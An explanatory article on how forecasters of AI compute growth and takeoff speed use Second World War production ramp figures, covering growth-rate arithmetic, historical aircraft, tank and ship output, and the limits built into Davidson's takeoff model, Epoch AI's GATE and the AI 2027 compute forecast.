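# Use of historical production ramp figures in AI compute and takeoff projections

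## Production ramps, growth rates and AI compute

A production ramp is a rapid rise in the yearly output of a physical product. The usual examples come from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons on a scale that peacetime industry had never attempted, and American car makers switched to building aircraft and tanks. Some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) cite these ramps to estimate how fast the world could build AI chips or robots if demand suddenly became enormous. Wartime is one of the few periods in which demand for complicated machines did jump like that. A forecaster has to decide which quantity a figure describes and how to apply it to a different product, and these choices can change the answer several-fold.

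### Takeoff and physical output

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a small share of work to automating nearly all of it. A takeoff projection estimates how long that period will last. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. He admits the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary.

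Davidson treats takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that developers need to train the more capable AI, where effective compute means training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which he splits up as follows:

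effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent on computation

The growth rates of the three terms add up to the growth rate of the whole. With rising human investment and no help from AI in the research, Davidson gets a takeoff of about 8 years. His full model, in which AI automates a growing part of research and of the economy, gives a median of about 3 years when he also varies the uncertain inputs.

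Physical output affects the last term because developers can buy more computation only if someone makes the chips. A developer can get around this for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. Davidson guesses that the share going to the largest training run would triple each year after "wake-up", the point at which investors or governments see AI's value and sharply raise spending. Once developers reach the cap on that share, growth in the simple version of his model drops from about fivefold to about 2.5-fold a year, and chip production becomes one of the limits on growth.

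*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. That leaves them a lot of room to grow by taking a larger share, but it could run out quickly. If two leading developers start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. Sustaining fourfold growth after that would require the world's investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

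The link to factories is more direct for robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes physical production growing at an accelerating rate once AI and robots can build more robots and factories, with physical labour perhaps eventually doubling in days or weeks. But ordinary factories have to make the first robots, and a forecaster might look to the 1940s for that stage.

### Annual multipliers and doubling times

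The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. A factory that makes 100 machines in one year and 280 in the next has a multiplier of 2.8x. The doubling time is how long output takes to double if the multiplier holds steady. After *t* years at a multiplier *m*, output has grown by *m* to the power *t*; setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*

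| Annual multiplier | Rise over one year | Continuous growth rate (ln *m*) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 25% | 0.22 | 37 months |
| 2.8x | 180% | 1.03 | 8 months |
| 4.5x | 350% | 1.50 | 5.5 months |

These multipliers are close to real ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, by Epoch AI researchers Denain and Rivière (2026), gives 1.25x and 2.8x for American fighter planes before and after wartime demand arrived, and 4.47x for American tanks at their wartime pace. Going from 1.25x to 2.8x shortens the doubling time by 29 months, while going from 2.8x to 4.5x shortens it by only two and a half months.

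The continuous growth rate in the table matters because some authors quote it without drawing much attention to the fact, as Davidson does throughout. His 22% a year for spending on AI computation means that spending is multiplied by *e* to the power 0.22, or about 1.25, each year and doubles roughly every three years. At that level the continuous rate is close to the ordinary percentage, which is about 25%. At 2.8x a year the continuous rate is 103% and the ordinary percentage is 180%, so confusing the two causes a large error.

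A multiplier also doesn't show how long growth lasts. Output that grows 2.8x in one year and then levels off has the same first-year multiplier as output that grows 2.8x a year for four years and becomes 61 times as large.

### Yearly output and the installed total

This arithmetic works for any growing quantity, but a ramp involves two, the number of machines made each year and the number in use, and they can grow at quite different rates. In a hypothetical example, factories have been making 100 machines a year, and 1,000 are in use. Output then grows 2.8x a year for three years and stays flat afterwards, and no machine wears out.

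| Year | Yearly output | Multiplier of output | Installed total | Multiplier of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 1,000 | |
| 1 | 280 | 2.8x | 1,280 | 1.28x |
| 2 | 784 | 2.8x | 2,064 | 1.61x |
| 3 | 2,195 | 2.8x | 4,259 | 2.06x |
| 4 | 2,195 | 1.0x | 6,454 | 1.52x |
| 5 | 2,195 | 1.0x | 8,649 | 1.34x |

In the first year, output almost triples but the total rises by little more than a quarter, because the new machines are few compared with the existing stock. When the ramp stops, output stays flat but the total keeps growing, by half in year 4 and by a third in year 5. Applying the factories' 2.8x growth rate to the machines in use would give about 22,000 machines in year 3, roughly five times the actual number.

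This mistake is easy to make with robot forecasts. *The Industrial Explosion* measures how long the number of robots in the world takes to double (the latest doubling took 6 years), whereas the doubling times in Denain and Rivière are for the number of robots made per year.

"AI compute" can likewise mean either the computing capacity of all installed AI chips or the capacity added in a year. The usual unit for both is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3.

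Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the installed total tripled while yearly additions grew 2.7x. The total grew faster than the additions because additions had grown even faster in the years before. In the first years of the invented ramp, the total grew more slowly than the additions. Epoch's figures imply that about two-thirds of the total at the end of 2025 was added that year. If the world had added the same amount in 2026, with no ramp, the total would still have grown by two-thirds.

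Published figures sometimes conflate growth in total compute with growth in additions. Epoch AI has described "total available computing capacity" as growing 3.3x a year since 2022, with a doubling time of 7 months, but it fitted that trend to the quantity of compute sold each quarter, so the figure measures growth in additions. The two rates converge over a long stretch of steady growth, so the distinction matters mainly at the start of a ramp and just after one. More recently, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026 that additions have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. According to Epoch AI, additions grew roughly 6x in 2023.

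The 6x figure depends on the period chosen. In Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia's sales of compute in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.8 times those of the last quarter of 2022, but its sales for all of 2023 were about 4 times those of the year before. A comparison between a modern ramp and a wartime one therefore needs both multipliers to cover the same kind of period.

Improvements in quality also complicate the comparison, more for chips than for tanks. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of chips Nvidia sold per quarter rose 2.2-fold in the same table, while their capacity in H100-equivalents rose 5.3-fold, mostly because the chips were better. Wartime figures for aircraft or tanks count units, so the 2.2-fold rise is the fairer comparison. A forecaster projecting compute must add the improvement in chips separately, as Davidson does when he splits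 spending from computation per dollar.

Chips also take time to install after delivery, so fewer are operating than have been sold. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

### What a historical figure can do in a projection

A wartime figure can be used just to show that a rate is possible. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd points out that car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years" during the war, then asks how many robots today's car factories could make. The precedent counters the objection that industry cannot change products that fast, but does not show that it would do so again. Denain and Rivière likewise caution that their historical cases suggest fast growth is physically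 achievable, but do not show what would limit robot production or whether it could grow faster still.

Using the historical growth rate as an upper or lower limit requires more justification. If that rate is 2.8x a year, an upper limit would cut a projection of 5x a year to 2.8x, while a lower limit would raise a projection of 2x to 2.8x. The upper limit is defensible only if wartime mobilisation came close to the most that industry can do, which observed cases alone cannot establish, however many there are. The lower limit requires some reason to think that the new ramp will have at least the advantages of the old one. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* offers such a reason for robots. They argue that if superintelligent AI takes part at every level of the process, the wartime pace, raised perhaps fivefold, should be the lower limit, and only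 physics or biology sets the upper one.

The figure can also supply a speed-up factor. The forecaster takes the change in growth rate from before the war to during it, rather than the wartime rate itself, and applies that change to a product's current growth. Denain and Rivière do this with factors of 1.4 to 2.2. Todd's essay, in the version 80,000 Hours carries, instead applies a factor for AI to the historical record. He guesses that a scale-up with superintelligent help could go 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history.

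The share of national income that a country spent on arms in wartime might also indicate how much it could spend on AI. This gives a level of spending but not how soon the country could reach it, so estimating the length of takeoff also requires a ramp rate. Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of American GDP. A hypothetical wartime share of 30% would therefore allow a tenfold rise, which would take a little over two years at 2.8x a year and more than ten years at 1.25x.

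Davidson guesses that world spending on AI computation would double about every three years after wake-up. His evidence includes wartime munitions production, recent semiconductor revenue and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He treats the munitions as part of a reference class, a set of past cases for estimating how a new one will go, and gives a central guess without a limit. This use doesn't fit neatly into any of the roles above.

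### Three ways to carry a wartime rate over to a new product

Suppose a pump sells 1,000 units a year, its output has been growing 1.4x a year, and demand then surges. A forecaster knows one historical case, a weapon whose output grew 1.25x a year before a war and 2.8x a year during it. What annual growth multiplier should the forecaster now use for the pump?

One way to apply the weapon's wartime ramp to the pump is to copy the wartime multiplier of 2.8x. Another is to multiply the pump's own 1.4x by the ratio of the weapon's wartime multiplier to its prewar one, 2.8 / 1.25 = 2.24, which gives about 3.1x. A third is to scale the exponential growth rate. The weapon's continuous growth rate rose from 0.22 to 1.03, a 4.6-fold increase, and the same increase in the pump's rate gives 1.4^4.6, or about 4.7x.

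| Method | New multiplier | Doubling time | Output after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand shock | 1.4x | 24.7 months | 2,700 |
| Copy the wartime multiplier | 2.8x | 8.1 months | 22,000 |
| Multiply by the ratio of multipliers | 3.1x | 7.3 months | 31,000 |
| Scale the growth rate | 4.7x | 5.4 months | 105,000 |

Applied to the same history, the three methods give answers that differ almost fivefold after three years. In terms of continuous growth rates, copying replaces the pump's rate with the weapon's wartime rate, the ratio adds the weapon's wartime increase to the pump's rate, and scaling multiplies the pump's rate by the factor by which the weapon's rate rose. All three agree only when the new product was already growing at the weapon's prewar 1.25x a year. For a slower-growing pump, at 1.1x a year, the order reverses, and copying still gives 2.8x, while the ratio gives 2.5x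 and scaling only 1.6x.

Scaling is the hardest of these methods to trust because it depends so heavily on the prewar growth rate. If the weapon's output had been growing 1.15x before the war instead of 1.25x, the ratio method's projection for the pump would rise from 3.1x to 3.4x, while scaling's would rise from 4.7x to nearly 12x. For a weapon whose prewar output was flat, scaling gives no result because it requires dividing by zero. Copying avoids this problem, but it assumes that a pump and a weapon ramp alike regardless of how fast each was growing before. The ratio method, which Denain and Rivière use for robots, falls between the two, but it is weak for products that are already growing fast. It would project 9x growth for a product that already quadruples every year, and a weapon that went from 1.25x to 2.8x is poor evidence that any factory could manage that.

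The ambiguity also affects phrases that seem clear without a stated method of calculation, such as Todd's "2–10 times faster". If growth starts at 2.8x a year, twice as fast could mean 5.6x a year, or it could mean that each doubling takes half as long, which gives 7.8x a year. Ten times as fast could mean either 28x or nearly 30,000x a year.

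## What growth rates wartime production reached

Military aircraft output in the United States doubled every year, on average, between 1940 and 1944. Growth slowed steeply over that period. Output more than tripled in 1941 but rose only 12% in 1944. The average also changes considerably depending on the years and units used.

### Yearly output

The table gives American output from 1939 to 1944, with the annual multiplier in brackets. The aircraft counts come from AIA's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1959* (1959), a yearbook of the aircraft makers' trade association. The weights of finished airframes come from the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*, and the shipping figures from the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946).

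| Year | All aircraft | Military aircraft | Military airframes, million lb | Merchant ships, million deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 5,856 | 2,195 | | 0.34 |
| 1940 | 12,813 (2.2x) | 6,028 (2.7x) | 23 | 0.64 (1.9x) |
| 1941 | 26,289 (2.1x) | 19,445 (3.2x) | 81 (3.5x) | 1.16 (1.8x) |
| 1942 | 47,675 (1.8x) | 47,675 (2.5x) | 276 (3.4x) | 8.09 (7.0x) |
| 1943 | 85,433 (1.8x) | 85,433 (1.8x) | 654 (2.4x) | 19.27 (2.4x) |
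| 1944 | 95,272 (1.1x) | 95,272 (1.1x) | 961 (1.5x) | 16.30 (0.8x) |

Only the first column includes civil aircraft. Factories made 6,785 of them in 1940, more than half of that year's total, and none from 1942 to 1944. A count of all aircraft therefore starts from a much higher base and grows more slowly than a count of military aircraft. The military figures include planes that Canadian factories built with American money. Official counts differ slightly from one another. AIA's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1956* (1956) lists 96,318 military aircraft for 1944, but a 1% difference hardly affects the multipliers.

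The shipping column covers the Maritime Commission's own building programme, which came to include tugs, barges and landing craft as well as cargo ships. The 1944 figure is the commission's overall total minus the tonnage for the other years. It is lower than the 1943 figure partly because tonnage here measures carrying capacity, and yards had turned to military vessels, which carry little cargo for their size. The commission reported that output in 1944 slightly exceeded that of 1943 when measured by the weight of the empty ships.

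Tank production grew faster than any of these at first. *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996) gives 309 tanks for 1940, and Crawford and Cook (1952), in *Procurement*, a volume of Army statistics, give about 25,000 for 1942 and 29,500 for 1943. Output therefore grew about ninefold a year from 1940 to 1942, but only 1.2x in 1943. It must have fallen after that, because the wartime total of 88,430 leaves at most 33,600 tanks for 1944 and 1945 together.

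### Choice of years and units

Averaging the multipliers over several years gives one headline rate, but the answer depends on which years go in.

| Measure | 1940–43 | 1940–44 | 1942–44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aircraft, by number | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Military aircraft, by number | 2.4x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| Military airframes, by weight | 3.0x | 2.5x | 1.9x |
| Merchant ships, by tonnage | 3.1x | 2.2x | 1.4x |

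Output doubles in about seven months at the top of this range and in two years at the bottom. Tanks are the clearest case of an average hiding uneven growth. Their output grew an average of 4.6x a year from 1940 to 1943, close to the 4.47x that Denain and Rivière give, but that figure combines two years of very rapid growth with one in which output barely rose.

Ending the period in 1943 raises the average growth rates because growth had almost stopped by then. According to Crawford and Cook, the War Department took delivery of $9.2 billion of equipment in the last quarter of 1943, and every quarter of 1944 came within about 1% of that. Monthly aircraft output peaked at 9,086 in March 1944 and fell to 6,585 by December. The 1944 total was still 1.1x the 1943 total, but only because factories had started 1943 at about 5,000 a month.

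War Department deliveries could also grow faster over short periods than any full-year figure shows. They rose 52% between the first and second quarters of 1942. Four quarters at that pace would have multiplied deliveries more than fivefold, but the actual multiplier for 1942 was 3.8x.

The starting year matters for ships because their fastest growth came late. In 1939 the Maritime Commission doubled its schedule of 50 ships a year, and by 1941 it had contracts for 400 a year, but tonnage grew 1.8x in 1941. The number of yards able to build ocean-going ships had risen from 10 in 1937 to 40 by the end of 1941, but the first Liberty ships, the standardized freighters at the centre of the programme, took about 35 weeks each to build. The sevenfold jump came in 1942. A forecaster who counts from when demand rises, as takeoff models do from wake-up, should not expect the 1942 multiplier in the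 first year.

Aircraft counts also leave out the shift to heavier types. In 1940, 45% of the military aircraft produced were trainers and 1% were heavy bombers. By 1944 trainers had fallen to 8% and heavy bombers had risen to 16%, so the average airframe weight rose from about 3,800 pounds to 10,100. Output therefore rose 42-fold by weight, compared with 16-fold by number. *The Production Record*, a chapter in the air forces' official history, gives increases of 27-fold by total engine horsepower, 30-fold by money value and 45-fold by weight. Its weight figure is higher because it includes spare parts.

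The weight of aircraft produced seems a better measure of how much work the factories did than the number of planes, since a bomber takes far more labour and material than a trainer. But weight can mislead a forecaster whose product will stay the same size. A single class of aircraft is a closer comparison in that case, though the growth rate depends on the class chosen. From 1940 to 1944, fighter output grew 2.2x a year, while heavy bomber output grew 4.0x a year from a base of just 61 planes.

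### Single products and the whole economy

The economy as a whole grew much more slowly. Real GDP grew roughly 17 to 19% in each of 1941, 1942 and 1943, and about 8% in 1944, according to the US national accounts. The annual multiplier was therefore never more than 1.2x. Total output rose by about three-quarters from 1940 to 1944, while the number of military aircraft built per year rose 16-fold.

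Output of a single product can grow this fast because it starts small and can draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) puts the industry's workforce at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million at its peak in late 1943. Industries cannot all expand 20-fold by hiring from one another, so GDP figures are a closer comparison than aircraft figures for forecasts of an economy-wide industrial explosion, and they show much slower growth.

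Wartime GDP figures are hard to adjust for inflation. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, points out that munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing in 1944 and that households never bought them, so they had no market price. Statisticians had to decide how much of a weapon's higher cost reflected better quality and how much was inflation. Field reports that Commerce Department economists assumed during the war that munitions prices were flat, and that a later official index shows them falling. If that index overstates the fall, real growth was slower still.

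### Ramps that fell short

After entering the First World War in 1917, the United States planned to build more than 22,000 military aircraft by the middle of 1918. AIA's series lists 2,013 for 1917 and 13,991 for 1918, so the country was still well short at the end of 1918. Output grew sevenfold that year, faster than in any year of the 1940s aircraft ramp, but from such a small base that the country still missed its target. Output fell to 682 in 1919.

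Shipbuilding in that war had the same problem. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Merchant Marine and National Defense* (1945) says the government built more than 8 million tons of merchant ships between 1916 and 1921, but few were ready before the fighting ended. It quotes Emory Land, chairman of the Maritime Commission, complaining in 1941 about 2,300 ships of which "not a damned one of them ever got in the show". Land was building the next emergency fleet and had a reason to disparage the last one, but the dates support his basic complaint.

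Aircraft and tank production in the 1940s also missed targets. In January 1942 President Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year, and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks the next. Over the two years factories delivered 72% of the aircraft and 45% of the tanks. Shipyards beat a two-year goal of 24 million tons by more than 3 million.

Economists at the War Production Board, the agency directing wartime industry, had foreseen the problem. Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan compared the military's total demands with the labour, materials and plant that the economy could supply, and concluded in 1942 that the country could not meet the targets. They also warned that trying to meet them all would unbalance production, leaving some weapons unfinished for lack of parts. General Brehon Somervell, the Army's head of supply, rejected their analysis in what historians call the feasibility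 dispute, but the military chiefs cut the 1943 programme in late 1942.

The dispute makes it harder to use the wartime record as a ceiling on growth. Crawford and Cook attribute the 1943 slowdown to shortages of workers, materials and plant, which suggests a physical limit. But the government also chose to lower its tank goals, stop ordering Liberty ships after April 1944 and cut aluminium production that year because it feared a surplus. The later multipliers therefore reflect falling demand as well as limited supply.

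Leaving out disappointing cases biases a reference class because a forecaster doesn't know in advance which kind of case the new one will be. Suppose demand surges for ten products, and output triples each year for four of them but grows only 1.3x a year for the other six. Someone who collects examples by looking for famous ramps will find the four and predict 27-fold growth over three years, although output of the other six grew only 2.2-fold in that time.

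Some production ramps in the Second World War were also slow. Factories delivered only 118 B-32 heavy bombers, nearly all of them in 1945, against more than 18,000 B-24s. Heavy tanks reached volume production in 1945, too late for much use. A fairer reference class would consist of cases chosen by the rise in demand, before looking at output. The same test applies to the six demand shocks in Denain and Rivière.

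Adding failures might lengthen the expected delay before useful quantities arrive, or raise the chance that they arrive too late. A forecaster who records only growth rates would miss both effects. The average multiplier would not necessarily fall, as the 1918 aircraft figures show.

### Where the extra output came from

Wartime industry could increase output by using idle capacity, converting existing factories, building new plants or becoming more productive. These sources of growth matter to a forecaster because a new production ramp may not have the same ones.

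Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, reports that US unemployment fell from 10.9% in May 1940 to 1.5% in August 1945. If the labour force had stayed the same size, that fall would have raised employment by about a tenth. Idle labour helps to explain the growth of GDP, but aircraft makers' 20-fold rise in employment also required workers from other industries and people who had not previously held jobs. Field says that surplus gave way to shortages in 1942.

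Conversion, the refitting of existing factories for new products, supplied much of the rest, but it was slow and difficult. Rockoff recounts Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A in 1927, which cut its output from 1.55 million cars to 400,000 in a year even though both products were cars. In the 1940s Ford set out to mass-produce B-24 bombers at Willow Run in Michigan. According to *The Production Record*, Ford got started later than most aircraft makers because car-making methods proved hard to adapt and the company needed more help than it had expected. Willow Run delivered 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. The precedent Todd cites for converting car factories to make robots therefore includes a slow first year or two, even with Ford's resources.

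Much of the capacity was new. Aircraft factory floor space grew perhaps 12-fold, according to *The Production Record*, and almost 80 shipyards eventually held Maritime Commission contracts. By Field's estimate, counting government-owned plant raises the manufacturing capital stock by 8% in 1941 and 50% in 1944. The government paid for factories that private firms would probably have hesitated to build for a temporary market.

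Historians disagree most about productivity. The official historians argue in *The Production Record* that new production techniques mattered more than any other factor in aircraft production. Their own figures make this look doubtful at first. If output by weight rose 45-fold and the workforce 16-fold, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold. Output therefore doubled about five and a half times, with roughly four doublings coming from additional workers and one and a half from higher output per worker. The historians' best answer is that the new techniques made the larger workforce possible, since assembly lines let companies use unskilled people they could not have trained in time to build aircraft the old way.

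The gains on particular products were large. The average Liberty ship took 122 days to build in June 1942 and about 39 in December 1943, as yards welded together large prefabricated sections. Republic cut the labour needed to build a P-47 fighter from 22,200 hours to 9,100 in a year. Evidence of this kind supports the traditional view that wartime mobilization laid the foundations for America's postwar growth. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II*, attributes this view to the economist Robert Gordon, among others.

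Field disagrees, and argues that manufacturing productivity fell. His main measure is total factor productivity, which is output relative to a weighted combination of labour and capital. Its growth rate is

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

He finds that it rose by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941, then declined by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. In his account, the war forced companies to switch from products they made well to ones they had never made. Shortages then interrupted production, and firms hoarded materials. Most of what they learned applied only to products that nobody wanted after the war.

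Productivity across manufacturing could fall even as each bomber took fewer hours to build than the one before. In Field's example, a factory's costs fall as it makes more B-24s. The factory then switches to B-29s, which cost about three times as much on average, and costs begin to fall again from the higher level. Each production run shows improvement, but whether the factory ended up more productive depends on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s, and there was no market to determine their relative value.

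Field says that Gordon remains unconvinced. The economist Peter Meyer has questioned how Field measures capital and how he accounts for wartime recruits who had less skill and experience than existing workers. If Field's method overstates those recruits' contribution, the actual fall in productivity was smaller than he estimates. Field answers that experienced men lost some of their advantage when the products they made changed, and that he has probably understated the growth of capital, which would make the fall larger. He also cites a study by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro in which manufacturing productivity fell in the first years of later American defence build-ups.

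Field's evidence is stronger on the war's lasting effects than on the war years. His comparison of 1941 with 1948 avoids the worst of the wartime price problems, but it includes the return to peacetime production, so it cannot show that the decline happened in 1942–44. He accepts that his yearly estimates for the war are less certain, and supports them with accounts of shortages and stoppages.

None of this changes the number of aircraft or ships delivered. If Field is right, the wartime multipliers came mainly from an enormous transfer of labour and capital, and a new industry would need a similar transfer to match them. Rockoff, who finds most of the argument persuasive, is encouraged by it. He reasons that if the surge came from hard work and heavy spending rather than a miracle, the country could do it again to convert to renewable energy.

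## Limits on compute growth in takeoff models and compute forecasts

Davidson's takeoff model uses wartime munitions output as evidence of how fast the world could expand chip production, though the figure has little effect on his results. Epoch AI's economic model GATE and a separate Epoch AI argument about lead times rely instead on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The compute forecast accompanying the scenario *AI 2027* starts from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

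### Munitions in Davidson's estimate of chip growth

Davidson puts the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them at 10,000-fold, a compromise between widely differing estimates. In the summary that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, he guesses from the improvement between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the gap might be 100,000-fold. Comparing brains of different sizes suggests about 100-fold.

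After wake-up, Davidson expects factory capacity rather than budgets to limit how much computation the world can buy, so he treats spending on computation as roughly equivalent to the number of chips. His full *Takeoff speeds report* compares several kinds of evidence on how fast that number could grow. All growth rates are continuous.

| Evidence | Growth per year | Range Davidson takes from it |
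|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Wartime munitions output | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He finds industry revenue the least informative and averages the midpoints of the other three ranges:

(22.5 + 25 + 17.5) / 3 ≈ 22% a year

Without the munitions, the average would be 20%, and the annual multiplier would fall from 1.25x to 1.22x. In the simple version of his model, effective compute grows at a continuous rate of about 92% a year once the largest training run reaches its maximum share of the world's chips. Removing the wartime evidence would slow that growth by only about 2%.

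Davidson also discounts the wartime record. Most of the countries he looked at expanded munitions output by 20–45% a year. The United States reached 80%, or 2.2x, which is close to the growth of its military aircraft output, which doubled each year on average from 1940 to 1944. But he notes that US munitions output started from a much lower share of GDP. He favours the lower part of the range because companies refitted existing factories to make munitions, which they could not do for cutting-edge chips.

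The point about refitting seems right, but a low starting base is a weaker reason to set the American figure aside. Davidson put the AI chip market at about $20 billion when the whole semiconductor industry had revenue of $550 billion, so AI chips started from a low base too. They can grow quickly for a while by taking capacity from other chips. Davidson saw this happening and therefore thought the AI chip market's growth of about 30% a year was a poor guide to how fast the industry could add capacity. His 22% is a reasonable guess for the chip industry as a whole, but it is probably too low for AI chips until they make up most of the industry's advanced output.

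He says he would be surprised by a true rate below 10% or above 40%, which correspond to multipliers of 1.1x and 1.5x. But the full model does not hold growth to 22%. For example, when AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster.

### Davidson's other limits

Davidson also estimates how fast the research behind better chips would expand. In the model, the people and equipment devoted to this research grow about 4% a year before "wake-up", the point when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and 17% a year after it. The 17% is based partly on American defence and space research after the Second World War, a record of research spending rather than factory output.

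Historically, each doubling of cumulative research spending has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. If cumulative spending grew 17% a year, computation per dollar would grow about 85% a year, or 2.3x when compounded continuously. But past spending makes up most of the total at first, so the total's annual growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. Early in a takeoff, computation per dollar therefore keeps doubling only about every three years.

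Davidson gives inconsistent figures for how fast the largest training run's share of the world's chips would rise. His summary says it would triple each year but gives a continuous rate of 72%, which is only about 2.1x a year. The full report suggests tenfold growth every two years in one place and 75% a year in another. He reports fivefold yearly growth in effective compute for this stage, which fits the slower rate.

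He caps world spending on computation at 10% of world product, or about $10 trillion a year, and guesses that the largest training run could use a tenth of that. He also mentions a cap of 30%, apparently left over from an earlier version. He bases the 10% cap on wages, which are about 60% of GDP. If AI did much of the work people do now, the world might spend a comparable amount to run it, and he lowers that figure to allow for other costs. He does not use wartime spending shares in this argument.

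The cap rarely matters, because his simulations usually reach full automation before spending gets that high. Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach $1 trillion in 2026, so spending could still rise roughly elevenfold before reaching 10% of world product. At 22% growth a year, that would take about 11 years.

### Adjustment costs in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has no maximum growth rate for compute. A planner who wants to maximize the value of present and future consumption decides how much to invest, and faster expansion costs disproportionately more. Let *x* be the compute added per year as a fraction of the installed total. The paper's cost formula then implies that each unit of compute costs the following multiple of its ordinary price:

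cost multiple = ((*ax* + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ*ax*)

Here *a* is a timescale, 2 years by default, and χ sets how steeply costs rise, with a default of 4.

| Compute added per year, relative to the installed total | Multiple of the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

Going from 100% to 200% a year doubles the amount of compute bought and raises the total bill nearly eightfold.

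The evidence for the timescale is VerWey's study of 635 chip factories, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. There is less evidence for the exponent. The model uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, and the paper uses a higher one for compute because the compute supply chain is harder to expand. No wartime figure supports either parameter.

GATE also caps total computation, based on how much heat the Earth could safely shed. This cap is irrelevant to the coming decade, because by the paper's figure for an H100, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about one 300-millionth of the maximum.

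Despite these costs, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world product. They explain that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that value if it automated every task. Reaching full automation a year sooner might therefore be worth tens of trillions of dollars, enough to justify paying many times the ordinary price for chips. Because costs rise steeply with the speed of expansion, a planner also saves money by starting early and spreading the expansion over more years.

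Potlogea and Ho describe three optional additions that make the model more cautious:

- An R&D wedge reduces research investment because AI companies capture only part of its benefits. It barely changes initial AI investment.
- Investor uncertainty gives the planner reason to doubt how far automation can go, with a 50% chance in their example that AI never automates more than 30% of tasks. Together with the R&D wedge, it cuts initial investment to about 15% of world product, which is still around $16 trillion.
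- Labour frictions prevent workers who lose their jobs to AI from moving to other tasks.

With all three switched on, world product still grows 12% a year when AI can automate 40% of tasks, and more than 30% a year around full automation. Potlogea and Ho don't know why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or see something the model gets wrong. Epoch AI doesn't treat the output as its own forecast, and describes the quantitative predictions as unreliable in its documentation.

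The growth of AI compute in 2025 provides a rough check on the adjustment costs. Epoch AI estimates that the installed total tripled that year, a continuous growth rate of about 110%. At that rate, the formula gives a cost about 12 times the ordinary price. Roughly 13 million H100-equivalents were added, which would ordinarily cost about $530 billion at GATE's price of $40,000 each, but more than $6 trillion with the adjustment costs. Actual AI investment was well below that. GATE's default costs for rapid growth are therefore far too high for 2025, even though its recommended investment is far more than anyone made. This may be partly because chip makers could move existing capacity to AI without building new factories.

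### Supply-chain forecasts and AI 2040

Forecasts that look only a few years ahead can be based on what chip makers and their suppliers are already able to produce. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does this for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI begins to automate its own development. Based on supply chain bottlenecks, it projects that the world's installed AI compute will grow 2.25x a year until December 2027, about tenfold in total. The leading company's compute grows 40-fold over the same period, so its share of the world's total has to quadruple. The scenario's figures for robot factories come from a separate calculation.

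Supply-chain forecasts avoid comparing chips with tanks, but they can miss badly even over two years. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* gives an example from advanced packaging, the step that joins AI processors to their memory. In August 2023, an outside forecast predicted that the industry would package 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, up from about 15,000, with little chance that packaging would remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. By January 2025, another forecast predicted that TSMC alone would exceed 80,000 a month by the end of the year. Even so, TSMC said in July 2026 that packaging supply was still tight enough to limit its customers' growth.

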